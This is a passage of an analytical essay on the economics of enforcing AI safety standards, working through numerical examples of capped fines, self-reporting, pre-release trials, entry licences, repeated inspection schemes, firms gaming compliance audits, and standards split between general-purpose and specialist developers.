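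Limited assets are also a reason to fine the dangerous act rather than the accident. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. If the owner pays only after a rupture, the expected sanction has to be $10 million. If the owner pays for using the tank at all, $1 million is enough, and the owner is more likely to have that much. The difference is larger for rare disasters. Suppose a developer saves 100 by skipping tests, which creates a 1% chance of disaster. A fine imposed only after a disaster must be at least 10,000 to deter the developer, even if the regulator detects every disaster. A fine for skipping the tests, with a 25% chance of detection, must be at least 400.

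Large fines for small violations can also look unfair. Heyes quotes Harrington's argument that severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious, which limits fines politically even where the statute sets no maximum. Polinsky and Shavell give an economic reason to fine small violations less. The same inspection can uncover a late report and a missing safety test, so both have the same detection probability. Inspections must be frequent enough to deter the serious violation, for which the fine is already at its maximum, and at that frequency a smaller fine is enough to deter the late report. If the detection probability is 25%, the right fine is 40 for an act that does harm of 10, and the maximum of 400 for any act that does harm of 100 or more.

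Wrongful sanctions are another reason for restraint. Suppose that the regulator examines 25% of developers, wrongly clears 10% of the violators it examines and wrongly fines 10% of the compliant ones. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, both errors weaken deterrence. Defecting raises the expected fine by only

(1 − 0.1 − 0.1) × 25% × 400 = 80,

so a developer that saves 100 defects. Raising the fine to 500 would restore deterrence, but a compliant developer's expected fine would rise from 10 to 12.5. Polinsky and Shavell note, perhaps surprisingly, that mistakes alone don't justify a fine below the maximum if everyone is risk-neutral. The argument for a lower fine relies on people disliking risk, and it is strong when compliant parties far outnumber violators, since all of them bear the risk of a wrongful fine. Some will also spend too much on precautions to avoid being fined by mistake.

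Fines for minor violations may also have to stay low to preserve marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a less harmful violation over a more harmful one. If the fine is 400 for missing either one required test or twenty, a developer that can't finish on time has no reason to run the other nineteen. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a polluter does $100 of harm with each gallon it dumps, and its incentives are right if the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five. But a schedule that leaves room for larger fines may start too low to deter the first violation. In the table above, under a standard of 1, the graduated fines lead the high-cost developer to provide some safety, but the middle-cost developer, which would fully comply under a flat fine, does only half of what the standard requires.

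### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

Polinsky and Shavell's benchmark fine is the harm divided by the detection probability. If the harm is $1,000 and the detection probability is 25%, the fine is $4,000, so the expected fine is $1,000, equal to the harm. People then commit the act only if they gain more from it than others lose. A fine based on gain instead divides the developer's saving by the detection probability, which gives 400 in the running example.

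In the inspection game, a violation saved the developer 100 and caused 50 of harm. A fine based on harm would be 200, and the developer would still violate the standard. By Polinsky and Shavell's criterion that is the right outcome, because the standard requires 100 of safety work to prevent 50 of harm. A fine based on the developer's gain would be 400 and would enforce the standard anyway. Basing fines on harm therefore gives some protection against badly chosen standards, since fines based on gain will enforce any standard the regulator writes, as long as the required fine doesn't exceed the cap.

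When the harm is larger than the saving, both fines deter, but the fine based on harm leaves more room for error. Suppose the harm is 300. The fine based on harm is 1,200, and if the regulator underestimates the harm by 10%, the expected fine is still 270 and the developer complies. The fine based on gain is 400, and if the regulator underestimates the saving by 10%, the expected fine is 90 and the developer defects. A regulator that can estimate the harm even roughly should therefore prefer the larger fine, but here that is three times the cap. Under a tight cap, the regulator may be able to impose only the fine that just removes the gain, which leaves no margin for error.

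For AI developers, neither quantity is easy to measure. Staff and computing costs are recorded, but the value of releasing a model a month before a rival isn't, and estimates of the harm from a rare disaster can differ by orders of magnitude. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that a company that meets a fault standard pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may do too much of the activity. A developer could test every model as the law requires and still release more models than it would if it paid for all the damage they caused.

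### Reduced fines for self-reporting

A regulator with limited fines can spend less on detection by getting violators to report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added this possibility to the standard model of enforcement. In the running example, a developer that violates the standard and stays silent faces an expected fine of 100, so it will report if the fine for a reported violation is no more than 100. If that fine is set at 99, violators report and deterrence hardly changes. The regulator no longer has to find them, and they pay 99 for sure instead of risking a fine of 400.

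The regulator must still inspect the companies that report nothing. If it cuts the detection probability to 20% because it is receiving so many reports, the expected fine for staying silent falls to 80, and companies no longer have a financial reason to report and accept a reduced fine of 99. Self-reporting is already common in environmental law. Heyes cites 1990 research which found that American state agencies required it, on average, of 28% of air pollution sources and 84% of water pollution sources. For AI, the calculation leaves out another possible benefit of early reports. If a developer reports a dangerous capability soon after release, others may have time to prevent the harm.

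Developers may worry that the regulator will use a report of one violation to find others. Suppose that a developer has committed two violations, each with a fine of 400 and a 25% chance of detection. If it reports neither, it expects to pay 200. If it reports one for a reduced fine of 99, and the investigation that follows raises the chance of detecting the other to 50%, it expects to pay 299. Even if the regulator waived the fine for the reported violation, the developer would still expect to pay 200, the same as if it had stayed silent. Reporting both would cost 198, which is slightly better than silence, but only if the developer is sure that investigators won't find a third violation.

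The regulator could promise not to use a report as evidence of other violations, or it could extend the reduced fine to whatever the investigation uncovers. Either promise raises the commitment problem again, because the regulator gains by pursuing the larger case once it has the report. The regulator also can't stop customers or competitors from suing over what the report reveals. A developer can report only what it knows, so it can avoid deciding whether to report by not looking for problems. Reduced fines for reporting therefore work best with a duty to test.

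### Testing and approval before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether charges can replace such a duty. In their model, a developer first decides how many people may use a new algorithm in a trial, which may reveal how harmful it is. The developer then releases the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it. Because the developer bears only one person's share of the harm, without regulation it tests on too many people and sometimes releases algorithms it should withdraw.

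Charging the developer for the harm after it happens solves the problem if the developer and society agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose the regulator sees a 1% chance of harm of 5,000, while the developer sees a 0.2% chance. The regulator expects harm of 50, but the developer expects to pay only 10, so it will release a product that earns it 30. Limited liability, which Guerreiro and colleagues model as a cap equal to the developer's sales revenue, makes this worse. A developer whose liability is capped at 200 would expect to pay only 2, even if it accepted the regulator's 1% estimate.

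A charge before release, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, can get the final release decision right, but the developer may still choose a trial of the wrong size. In the model, a trial on *μ* people produces information with probability (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of people that guarantees information and *α* measures how effective small trials are. The best trial size depends on the ratio of the expected benefit of the information to the cost of exposing one more person. For example, in a population of 1,000,000 with *κ* = 10,000, *α* = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.01, the best trial has 2,500 people and a 50% chance of producing information. A developer that puts the ratio at 0.02 would test on 10,000 people. An optimistic developer overrates the chance that the trial will lead to a profitable release, so it chooses a trial that is too large. To correct this with a charge,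 the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would claim to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator cap the number of people in the trial, then approve or refuse full release based on the results. When uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator imposes no limits. In the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, even with limited liability. The regulator also doesn't need to commit to the policy in advance, because it does what is best in each period. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently discontinuous tax, which confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the right trial size, would work equally well, so their objection to charges applies to those that set the same rate for each user.

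The result assumes that the regulator shares society's beliefs, which define the best outcome, so the regulator can't be wrong in the way that the developer can. It also assumes that everyone sees the trial results and that withdrawal ends the harm. If a developer could conceal bad results, it and the regulator would again be playing the inspection game. Withdrawal would also not be possible for a developer that had published its model's weights.

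### Paying to enter the market

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design a mechanism for a regulator that can test how a model behaves but can't see its weights or training data. The developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets the highest price at which it may sell its service, depending on the test results, up to a cap. The aim is for every compliant developer to enter and every non-compliant one to stay out. This requires two conditions:

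- **Obedience.** No licence on the menu gives a non-compliant developer an expected return above the entry fee.
- **Feasibility.** For every compliant developer, at least one licence gives an expected return above the fee.

For example, suppose the fee is 100, the cap is 400, and a licence is worth 400 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A non-compliant model that passes 20% of the time brings in 80 on average, which is less than the fee, so its developer stays out. A compliant model that passes 60% of the time brings in 240, so its developer takes the licence. The licence deters non-compliant developers as long as their models pass at most 100/400, or 25%, of the time. Singh and colleagues show that this ratio of fee to cap is the false positive rate of a statistical test in which the regulator presumes the model non-compliant until the developer shows otherwise. The developer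 can propose its own licence, since the regulator only has to check that no non-compliant developer would profit from it.

The regulator can also build up the value of a licence over many tests. Suppose the standard requires more than 80% correct answers and the licence's starting value equals the fee of 100. Each correct answer multiplies its value by 1.1 and each wrong answer by 0.6. For a model that is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the developer can't expect to gain. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the value grows by 5% per question on average until it reaches the cap. Singh and colleagues tried a similar licence on bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds used for training appeared against water. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a model trained to rely less on the background reached the cap, while one that often relied on it didn't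 earn back the fee.

Their main theorem concerns a model's evidence distribution, the pattern of test results it tends to produce. A mechanism that meets both conditions exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the threshold counts as non-compliant. Convex means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Convexity is necessary because the expected return on a mixture is the average of the returns on its parts. If neither part can earn back the fee on any licence, the mixture can't either, so the regulator can't admit the mixture while excluding both parts.

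Many ordinary checklists fail this condition. Suppose that a model must be more than 80% accurate for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% and 70%, another scores 70% and 95%, and both fail. A developer that sends each query to one of them at random scores 82.5% for both groups and passes. Singh and colleagues describe such mixing as a way round the rule without any real improvement in the models. That seems too harsh in this case, since both groups do get 82.5% accuracy, but the regulator's problem is the same either way. It has two ways out:

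- **Treat all such mixtures as non-compliant.** This keeps the failing models out, but it also excludes a single, well-built model that scores 82.5% for both groups.
- **Replace the checklist with an average.** A threshold of 80% for the average admits both lopsided models, which average 82.5%. A threshold of 85% excludes them together with the well-built one.

Singh and colleagues note that the licence can also be a contract that penalises the developer according to the evidence, so a schedule of fines based on test results has the same limitation. A duty to file a report by a certain date doesn't have this limitation, because the regulator can check directly whether the report arrived.

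The entry fee avoids part of the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays before it sells anything, although a small compliant developer may not have the money. The mechanism doesn't remove the effect of optimism. If a developer's model passes 20% of the time but the developer believes it passes 40%, it expects a return of 160 and pays the fee of 100. But the model fails 80% of the time, and the developer then can't sell it, whereas a fine after release would come when people were already using it.

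## Repeated enforcement: scrutiny and fines that depend on past conduct

The fines and licences described so far depend only on the developer's current conduct. Most regulators deal with the same companies for years and can use what they found last year to decide how closely to inspect each company this year. This gives a regulator whose fines are capped another way to deter violations.

Economists took up the idea to explain a puzzle in American pollution control. *Regulatory dealing* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and that the expected penalty for violators it does pursue is small compared with the cost of compliance. Firms still comply a significant part of the time, which the basic condition can't explain. Some of this compliance may not be real. Heyes points out that agencies count a polluter as compliant unless they have shown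 otherwise, and he cites a 1979 official estimate that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

### A lenient group and a strict group

Landsberger and Meilijson (1982), in *Incentive generating state dependent penalty system*, studied tax audits whose probability depends on whether the authority has caught the taxpayer under-reporting before. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, applied the same idea to regulated firms. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out his model in full. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group, with rare inspections and low fines, and a strict group, with more frequent inspections and higher fines. Firms move between the groups under two rules:

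- If an inspector finds a violation in the lenient group, the firm moves to the strict group.
- If an inspector finds compliance in the strict group, the firm has a chance of returning to the lenient group.

Otherwise the firm stays where it is.

In the running example, complying costs the developer 100 per period. Suppose the regulator inspects 10% of the time in the lenient group and 20% in the strict group, and imposes the fine of 400 only in the strict group. Any inspection that finds a developer in the strict group compliant moves it back to the lenient group. The developer's discount factor is 0.95, so a cost of 100 next period counts as 95 today.

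Consider a developer that violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one. Let *L* and *S* be its total expected costs from now on, starting in the lenient and the strict group. Then

*L* = 0.95 × (0.9 × *L* + 0.1 × *S*)

*S* = 100 + 0.95 × (0.8 × *S* + 0.2 × *L*).

In the lenient group, the developer pays nothing this period and has a 10% chance of starting the next one in the strict group. In the strict group, it pays 100 and has a 20% chance of moving to the lenient group. The solution is *L* ≈ 567 and *S* ≈ 866. The table compares this plan with two others.

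| Developer's plan | Total cost from the lenient group | Total cost from the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Violate in the lenient group, comply in the strict group | 567 | 866 |
| Never comply | 1,048 | 1,600 |

The middle plan costs the developer least from either starting point. In the strict group, the expected fine is only 20% × 400 = 80, so violating would save the developer 20 this period. But complying gives it a 20% chance of leaving the group, which would save it 866 − 567 = 299 from the next period on. That chance is worth about 57 today, more than the 20 saved by violating. This extra deterrence is called enforcement leverage. With these inspection rates and this fine, it would make a developer in the strict group comply even if violating saved it up to about 185 before any fine.

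In the lenient group, the developer violates because complying would cost 100, while avoiding the 10% chance of moving to the strict group is worth only about 28 today. In each period, it has a 10% chance of leaving the lenient group if it is there and a 20% chance of leaving the strict group if it is there. Over time, it therefore spends a third of its periods in the strict group, where it complies. The average inspection rate is 13.3%. If the regulator inspected everyone at that rate, the expected fine would be about 53 and the developer would never comply.

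This result holds only if the developer is patient enough. If its discount factor were below about 0.59, the prospect of lighter scrutiny would not be worth the extra 20, and the developer would violate in both groups. A company that expects either to win a race within a year or to go out of business might discount the future this heavily.

### What leverage requires

Raymond (1999), in a paper also called *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, observed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and the regulator knows their compliance costs, and showed that the results may fail in a more general model. The example shows why. A developer that saves only 10 by violating would always comply if the regulator inspected everyone 13.3% of the time, but under Harrington's scheme it violates in the lenient group, where there is no fine. A developer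 that saves 200 never complies, so once caught it stays in the strict group permanently and uses up inspections. If each fine also costs the regulator 20 in litigation, keeping this developer in the strict group costs 5 per period, compared with 1 for a developer that complies there.

The regulator could deter the low-cost developer by charging the fine of 400 in the lenient group too. Any developer that saves less than 40 would then always comply. But this would make the lenient group less attractive, so developers in the strict group would have less reason to earn a return to it. The largest saving at which they would still comply would fall from about 185 to about 132.

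Cason and Gangadharan describe a later scheme by Friesen in which the regulator doesn't inspect firms in the lenient group. Instead, it moves them to the strict group at random, regardless of what they have done. If the chance of a move is 10%, the two equations for the developer in the example stay the same and it still complies a third of the time, while the average inspection rate halves to 6.7%. The drawback is that the regulator learns nothing about firms in the lenient group.

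Harrington's scheme also requires the regulator to make an unusual commitment to keep inspecting the strict group, where every developer complies, even though every developer in the lenient group is in violation. A regulator that chose afresh each period whom to inspect would send its inspectors to the lenient group, and the reward for compliance would disappear. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) suggests one reason a regulator might keep inspecting compliant firms. In its model, the regulator also inspects to learn about conditions that keep changing, so it never learns enough to stop. This motive acts as a commitment device and lowers violations. A regulator of AI might share it, because each new model can behave differently from the last.

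### When one violation is too many

The main objection to Harrington's scheme is that it tolerates violations in the lenient group. The developer in the example violates the standard two-thirds of the time, and the regulator plans for this. That may be acceptable for late paperwork, but not for skipping a test for a dangerous capability, because a single violation may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

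The saving is also small. At a cost of 5 per inspection, Harrington's scheme costs the regulator about 0.67 per period, while inspecting everyone 25% of the time costs 1.25 and produces full compliance. The higher inspection rate is better if an undetected violation does harm of more than about 1, and in the inspection game the harm was 50. Leverage is therefore useful mainly when the regulator can't inspect that often, for example because it can't hire enough qualified inspectors.

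Such a regulator can keep developers in the strict group for longer. If a developer that passed an inspection left the strict group only 20% of the time, it would still comply while in that group and would spend 71% of its time there. Cason and Gangadharan mention that Greenberg (1984) adds a third group for habitual offenders, which nobody can leave. If firms in the third group are inspected every period, and violating in the strict group risks a move there, the regulator can cut the 20% chance to 5%, and the developer complies 91% of the time. Cason and Gangadharan warn that if inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for violation, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. In the example, this would take roughly 110 periods on average with a 5% error rate.

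None of these changes produces full compliance. A developer that complied in both groups would pay 100 per period in either one, so a move to the strict group would cost it nothing and couldn't deter it from violating in the lenient group. Suppose the strict group also burdens developers that comply, because the regulator delays every release there for extra checks, which costs the developer 260 per period. A move to the strict group then costs a compliant developer about 1,083 in total, and a 10% chance of being moved is enough to deter violations in the lenient group. The delay is in effect a sanction outside the fine cap, and it heavily penalizes a developer that an inspector has wrongly accused.

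The regulator could also inspect past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan discuss tax audits that cover earlier years, and say that pollution inspections usually couldn't do the same because an inspector can't check last year's emissions. Safety tests are more like tax returns if the law requires developers to keep records of them. Suppose the regulator inspects each developer with probability 13.3% in each period, and each inspection also covers the two preceding periods, with a separate fine of 400 for each violation. The expected fine for skipping the tests in any one period is then about 133 after discounting, so the developer always complies. This depends on records that the developer can't easily forge, and an inspector may find a missing test only after the model has done damage.

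The regulator could also confine its tolerance to minor duties. *Regulatory dealing* offers an alternative explanation of the American puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. Suppose a developer saves 100 by skipping a safety test and 40 by neglecting its paperwork. Each violation carries a fine of 400, and there is a 20% chance of a single inspection that covers both, so the expected fine is 80 per violation. The developer then does the paperwork and skips the test, for a total expected cost of 120. If the regulator promises to overlook bad paperwork whenever the test is in order, the developer does the test and neglects the paperwork, which costs it 100. For AI, this leniency seems safer than Harrington's, provided that the regulator can tell in advance which duties are minor.

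### Responsive regulation

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Scholz described enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in the short run by acting against the other but both do better if they cooperate. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. The regulator can be flexible, giving advice and overlooking trivial faults, or enforce every rule to the letter. In this illustration, the developer's cost is listed first and the regulator's loss second.

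| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 100, 10 | 220, 5 |
| **Developer evades** | 0, 50 | 200, 40 |

If the regulator and developer play only once, the developer evades and the regulator is strict, although both would prefer that the developer comply and the regulator be flexible. If they play repeatedly, the regulator can start out flexible and then copy the developer's last move, a strategy called tit for tat. Evading once saves the developer 100 now. If it then returns to compliance, it pays 220 instead of 100 in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.95, that extra 120 is worth 114 today, which is more than the 100 saved, so the developer does better to keep complying.

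Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this into a general approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured sanctions as a pyramid. At the base the regulator persuades, and if that fails it moves up through warnings and fines to the suspension or loss of a licence. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. Part of their reasoning is that some firms comply because they think they should, and a regulator that begins with threats may destroy this motive. Okamoto and colleagues saw a similar effect in some AI agents. The pyramid also helps the regulator distinguish firms that respond to advice from those that respond only to sanctions.

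Reciprocity sustains cooperation only under certain conditions:

- **Both sides must value the future.** If the developer's discount factor is below about 0.83, one period of strict enforcement doesn't deter it.
- **The regulator must notice evasion.** If it notices less than about 88% of the time, one period of retaliation is too little. At a detection probability of 25%, it would have to keep up strict enforcement for four periods.
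- **Strict enforcement must be worse for the developer than cooperation.** If the most severe sanction is a small capped fine, the regulator has little to escalate to.
- **Mistakes must not start a feud.** If each side retaliates for the other's last move, one false finding can lead to a long series of reprisals, so the regulator has to forgive quickly.

The second condition is the hardest for AI. A regulator can see that a report is missing, but a developer that tests carelessly may look like one that tests well, so the regulator can spend years on persuasion without learning which it is dealing with. European enforcement already has something like a presumption of good faith. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal commentary, reports that the European Commission will focus on whether signatories of a voluntary code of practice adhere to it, and that signatories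 can expect "increased trust". In Harrington's scheme, by contrast, a company in the strict group has to pass an inspection to earn lighter scrutiny. A signature is much weaker evidence than a passed inspection, so the Commission would need to check early whether the trust is justified.

### Redesign after a sanction

Both approaches assume that the regulator recognises a violation when it happens again. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study a firm that can change the violation. The regulator first commits to a detection technology. The firm then decides whether to engage in harmful conduct and, if the regulator detects and sanctions it, whether to pay for a redesign. The redesigned conduct is still a violation, but the regulator has to detect it afresh.

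Because sanctions are limited, the game has three Markov perfect equilibria, in which each side's choice depends only on the current situation. In the first, the firm complies fully. In the second, it does harm until the regulator recognises the conduct, then stops. In the third, it redesigns the violation after every sanction and carries on.

A calculation simpler than the model shows how the three outcomes can arise. Suppose a violation earns the developer 100 per period until the regulator recognises it, which happens with probability *q* each period. Ignoring discounting, the violation earns 100/*q* on average before the developer pays the fine of 400. The developer can then stop, or pay 100 to redesign the violation.

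| Chance of recognition per period | Average earnings before recognition | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25% | Less than 400 | Complies |
| Between 20% and 25% | 400 to 500 | Violates once, then stops |
| Below 20% | More than 500 | Redesigns after every fine |

If the regulator raises the chance of recognition from 5% to 15%, its caseload rises from 5 to 15 cases per 100 periods. The developer pays more fines but never stops, so the harm stays the same. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. In their model, AI-assisted monitoring moves the firm from persistent redesign to the second equilibrium only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may add work without reducing total harm.

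Firms can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. If it cut the cost of a redesign from 100 to 20 in the example, the developer would keep redesigning until the chance of recognition reached about 24% instead of 20%. Jin and colleagues likewise find that this threshold rises when the firm adopts AI for this purpose.

The congestion result is a reason not to judge a regulator by the number of cases it brings. How far it applies to safety standards depends on the duty. A developer can't do much to disguise a missing report, but it can replace one inadequate test with another that looks different. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the same framework to competition law, where firms can use algorithms to change the technical form of collusion while keeping prices high. It distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that effective enforcement depends on how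 quickly agencies learn new patterns of conduct. It concludes that frustration with case-by-case enforcement doesn't by itself justify broad rules set in advance. The case for rules set in advance may be stronger in AI safety, since a duty to run a named test leaves developers less room to redesign their conduct than a general ban on harmful conduct does.

People also have to review the results of automated monitoring. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* gives the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which receives automated reports of all transactions in American securities markets and relies on algorithms because people couldn't read so much data. Jin and colleagues show that when there are too few people to review what an AI system flags, the system's false positive rate matters as much as its power to detect.

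Suppose a system scans 10,000 records a month, 20 of which show violations, and staff can review a random 100 of the records it flags.

| Violations the system flags | Harmless records it flags | Violations that staff review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 17% |
| 100% | 5% | 19% |
| 90% | 1% | 76% |

Perfect detection barely helps, because the true alarms still have to share 100 reviews with about 500 false ones. If these percentages were the chances of recognition in the redesign example, the developer would keep redesigning in the first two cases and comply in the third.

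### Gaming continuous monitoring

A developer that reports to the regulator regularly can also influence what the monitoring finds. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release, and its Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to publish regular reports and undergo annual audits. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a simulation to test how such reporting could go wrong.

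In each of 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports, a company reports a score between 0 and 1 and the number of people it covers. The true score drifts at random. When the auditor checks a round, it compares the reported score with the true one and flags any gap too large to be sampling error. For a score of 0.5, the largest gap allowed is about 0.031 if the report covers 1,000 people and about 0.098 if it covers 100.

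Burnat and Davidson programmed five ways of gaming the reports. The company can report old figures, overstate every score by 0.05, pick the best of five estimates, shrink the sample and overstate when the true score is low, or overstate only in rounds it knows the auditor will skip. They tested these strategies against five audit policies. Three fix the dates in advance: a single audit, an audit every third round, and four audits on randomly chosen dates that the company knows. The fourth audits every third round and also flags any report that covers fewer than 500 people. The fifth starts with two planned audits and checks every later round once it sees a suspicious gap. The table shows when four of the policies first catch three of the strategies.

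| Strategy | Single audit | Every third round | Every third round, with minimum sample | Escalation after suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always overstate | Round 6 | Round 3 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
| Overstate with a small sample | Never | Never | Round 3 | Never |
| Overstate only between audits | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Escalation is the closest of the five to Harrington's strict group. Against a company that always overstates, it halves the misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with an audit every third round. But a company that knows the planned audit dates reports honestly on those dates, so the auditor finds no misreporting and never escalates. Misreporting in unaudited rounds is then a quarter higher than with an audit every third round, because escalation starts with fewer audits.

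Keeping the dates secret removes this advantage. Burnat and Davidson tested two simple strategies for a company that faced the four random audits and knew only how the auditor drew the dates. The company either overstated all the time or guessed the dates, and the auditor caught both strategies in all 30 runs. This suggests that a regulator using von Stengel's roulette wheel should publish the odds of an inspection but reveal the dates only afterwards.

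More frequent audits don't solve the problem of small samples. A company that reports on only 100 people can overstate by 0.05 in every round, and even an auditor that checks every round will attribute the gap to sampling error. Heyes describes a related result from his own earlier model, in which firms invest in making violations hard to find, for instance by adding harmless areas to a plant for inspectors to visit. Firms invest more in hiding violations when inspections are more frequent, but less when inspections are more thorough. Requiring a minimum sample size makes audits more thorough, but it also flags honest companies with few users. An auditor might instead look for suspicious patterns. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates regulators that adjust the threshold and the audit rate when harm rises or firms' signals cluster near the legal boundary.

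The benchmark assigns no gains or fines, so it can show which tactics would work against a given policy but not which ones a company would choose. Burnat and Davidson also give the auditor perfect knowledge of the true score, which no regulator of AI has. Even so, when an honest company's reports contained ordinary sampling error, four regular audits produced at least one false alarm in 16.5% of runs. A statistical correction cut this to 4%, but the auditor then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that picked its best estimate. In a scheme that moves violators into a strict group, each uncorrected false alarm would put an honest developer in that group.

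## Models with several developers, downstream firms and self-interested regulators

Most of the models so far have one regulator and one developer. A real developer also has rivals that may release first, and it may sell its AI system to other firms that adapt it. Users can refuse the product, and the regulator may gain nothing by enforcing the law. Adding these features to the models changes some of the advice, including how strict a standard should be and which firms it should bind.

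### A general-purpose developer and a specialist

A hospital or a bank rarely trains a large AI model itself. More often, a specialist firm adapts a model that a general-purpose developer has already trained. A regulator can set a safety standard for either firm or for both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, compares these options in a game with four steps:

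1. The regulator announces the minimum level of safety for each firm.
2. The two firms bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The general developer brings the model to a safety level *β*₀, or abstains.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level *β*₁, or abstains.

If either firm abstains, both earn nothing. Otherwise, revenue is *r* × *β*₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. The general developer receives a share *δ* of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so its profit is

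general developer: *δ* × *r* × *β*₁ − *c*₀ × *β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*) × *r* × *β*₁ − *c*₁ × (*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and that the firms split the revenue equally. Backward induction then gives the outcome. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to the level of safety it receives, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The general developer foresees this and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns about 0.188.

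If the regulator now requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the product already reaches, the general developer can do no safety work and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. That costs the specialist 0.240 and brings it revenue of 0.245, so it still prefers to take part. The general developer earns 0.245, more than before, and final safety falls to 0.49.

A fall of 0.01 is small, but by the same formulas any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the general developer earns more by doing its share of the work. The range depends on how the firms split the revenue, and runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the general developer receives only 20%.

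In the paper's own calculation, the firms learn the standard and then choose the revenue split that maximises their joint profit. With a standard of 0.49, they give the general developer 87.75% of the revenue. The general developer then does half of the safety work and earns 0.370, while the specialist earns nothing. Final safety is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues report that backfiring also occurred in simulations with three other bargaining rules. A revised version of the paper drops the bargaining step and takes the split as given.

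The table applies the paper's formulas to several standards, with the revenue split equally throughout.

| Standard | General developer reaches | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the general developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
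| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they do without regulation. They could not reach this outcome through an informal promise, because once the general developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25 and earn 0.313, leaving the general developer worse off than without the deal. Regulation assures each firm that the other will do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. Companies may also want rules that burden their rivals, but this game can't show that motive because it has no rivals in it.

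Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue and costs are quadratic. In the fuller version of their model, where the firms also invest in performance, standards for the specialist alone or for both firms can backfire, but a standard for the general developer alone cannot.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither firm would provide any without regulation, and no standard could make matters worse. Backfiring is therefore more plausible for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers from a medical assistant, than for dangers to outsiders. The model also assumes that adapting a product never makes it less safe, but the paper's revised version cites research in which fine-tuning, the further training that specialists use to adapt an AI model, weakened its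 safeguards.

### Adding a fine to the model

Detection and the size of the fine do not affect these results because Laufer and colleagues assume penalties so strict that each firm either complies or abstains. The model is easy to extend, but doing so changes the advice.

Suppose only the specialist faces a standard, set at 1. It can break the standard by adding just its usual 0.25, and risk a fine. Doing so saves it 0.0625 if the general developer has reached 0.5, but 0.25 if the general developer has reached only 0.25. The specialist is therefore harder to deter when the general developer has done less.

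With an expected fine of 0.0625, the specialist complies only if the general developer has reached at least 0.5. The general developer earns 0.25 by going to 0.5, but at most 0.188 if it stops short and the specialist breaks the standard, so it goes to 0.5. A standard for the specialist alone therefore produces the same outcome as the pair of standards in the last row of the table.

A higher expected fine lets the general developer do less. Once the fine reaches about 0.21, the general developer stops at 0.29 and the specialist earns nothing. If the expected fine is below about 0.037, keeping the specialist compliant is too expensive for the general developer. Both firms then go back to adding 0.25, the specialist risks the fine, and final safety is 0.5. The case for regulating both firms thus depends partly on assuming overwhelming penalties. Regulating both is still the safer choice for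 a regulator that can't estimate the expected fine accurately, because the moderate fine works only within a fairly narrow range.

### A race between developers

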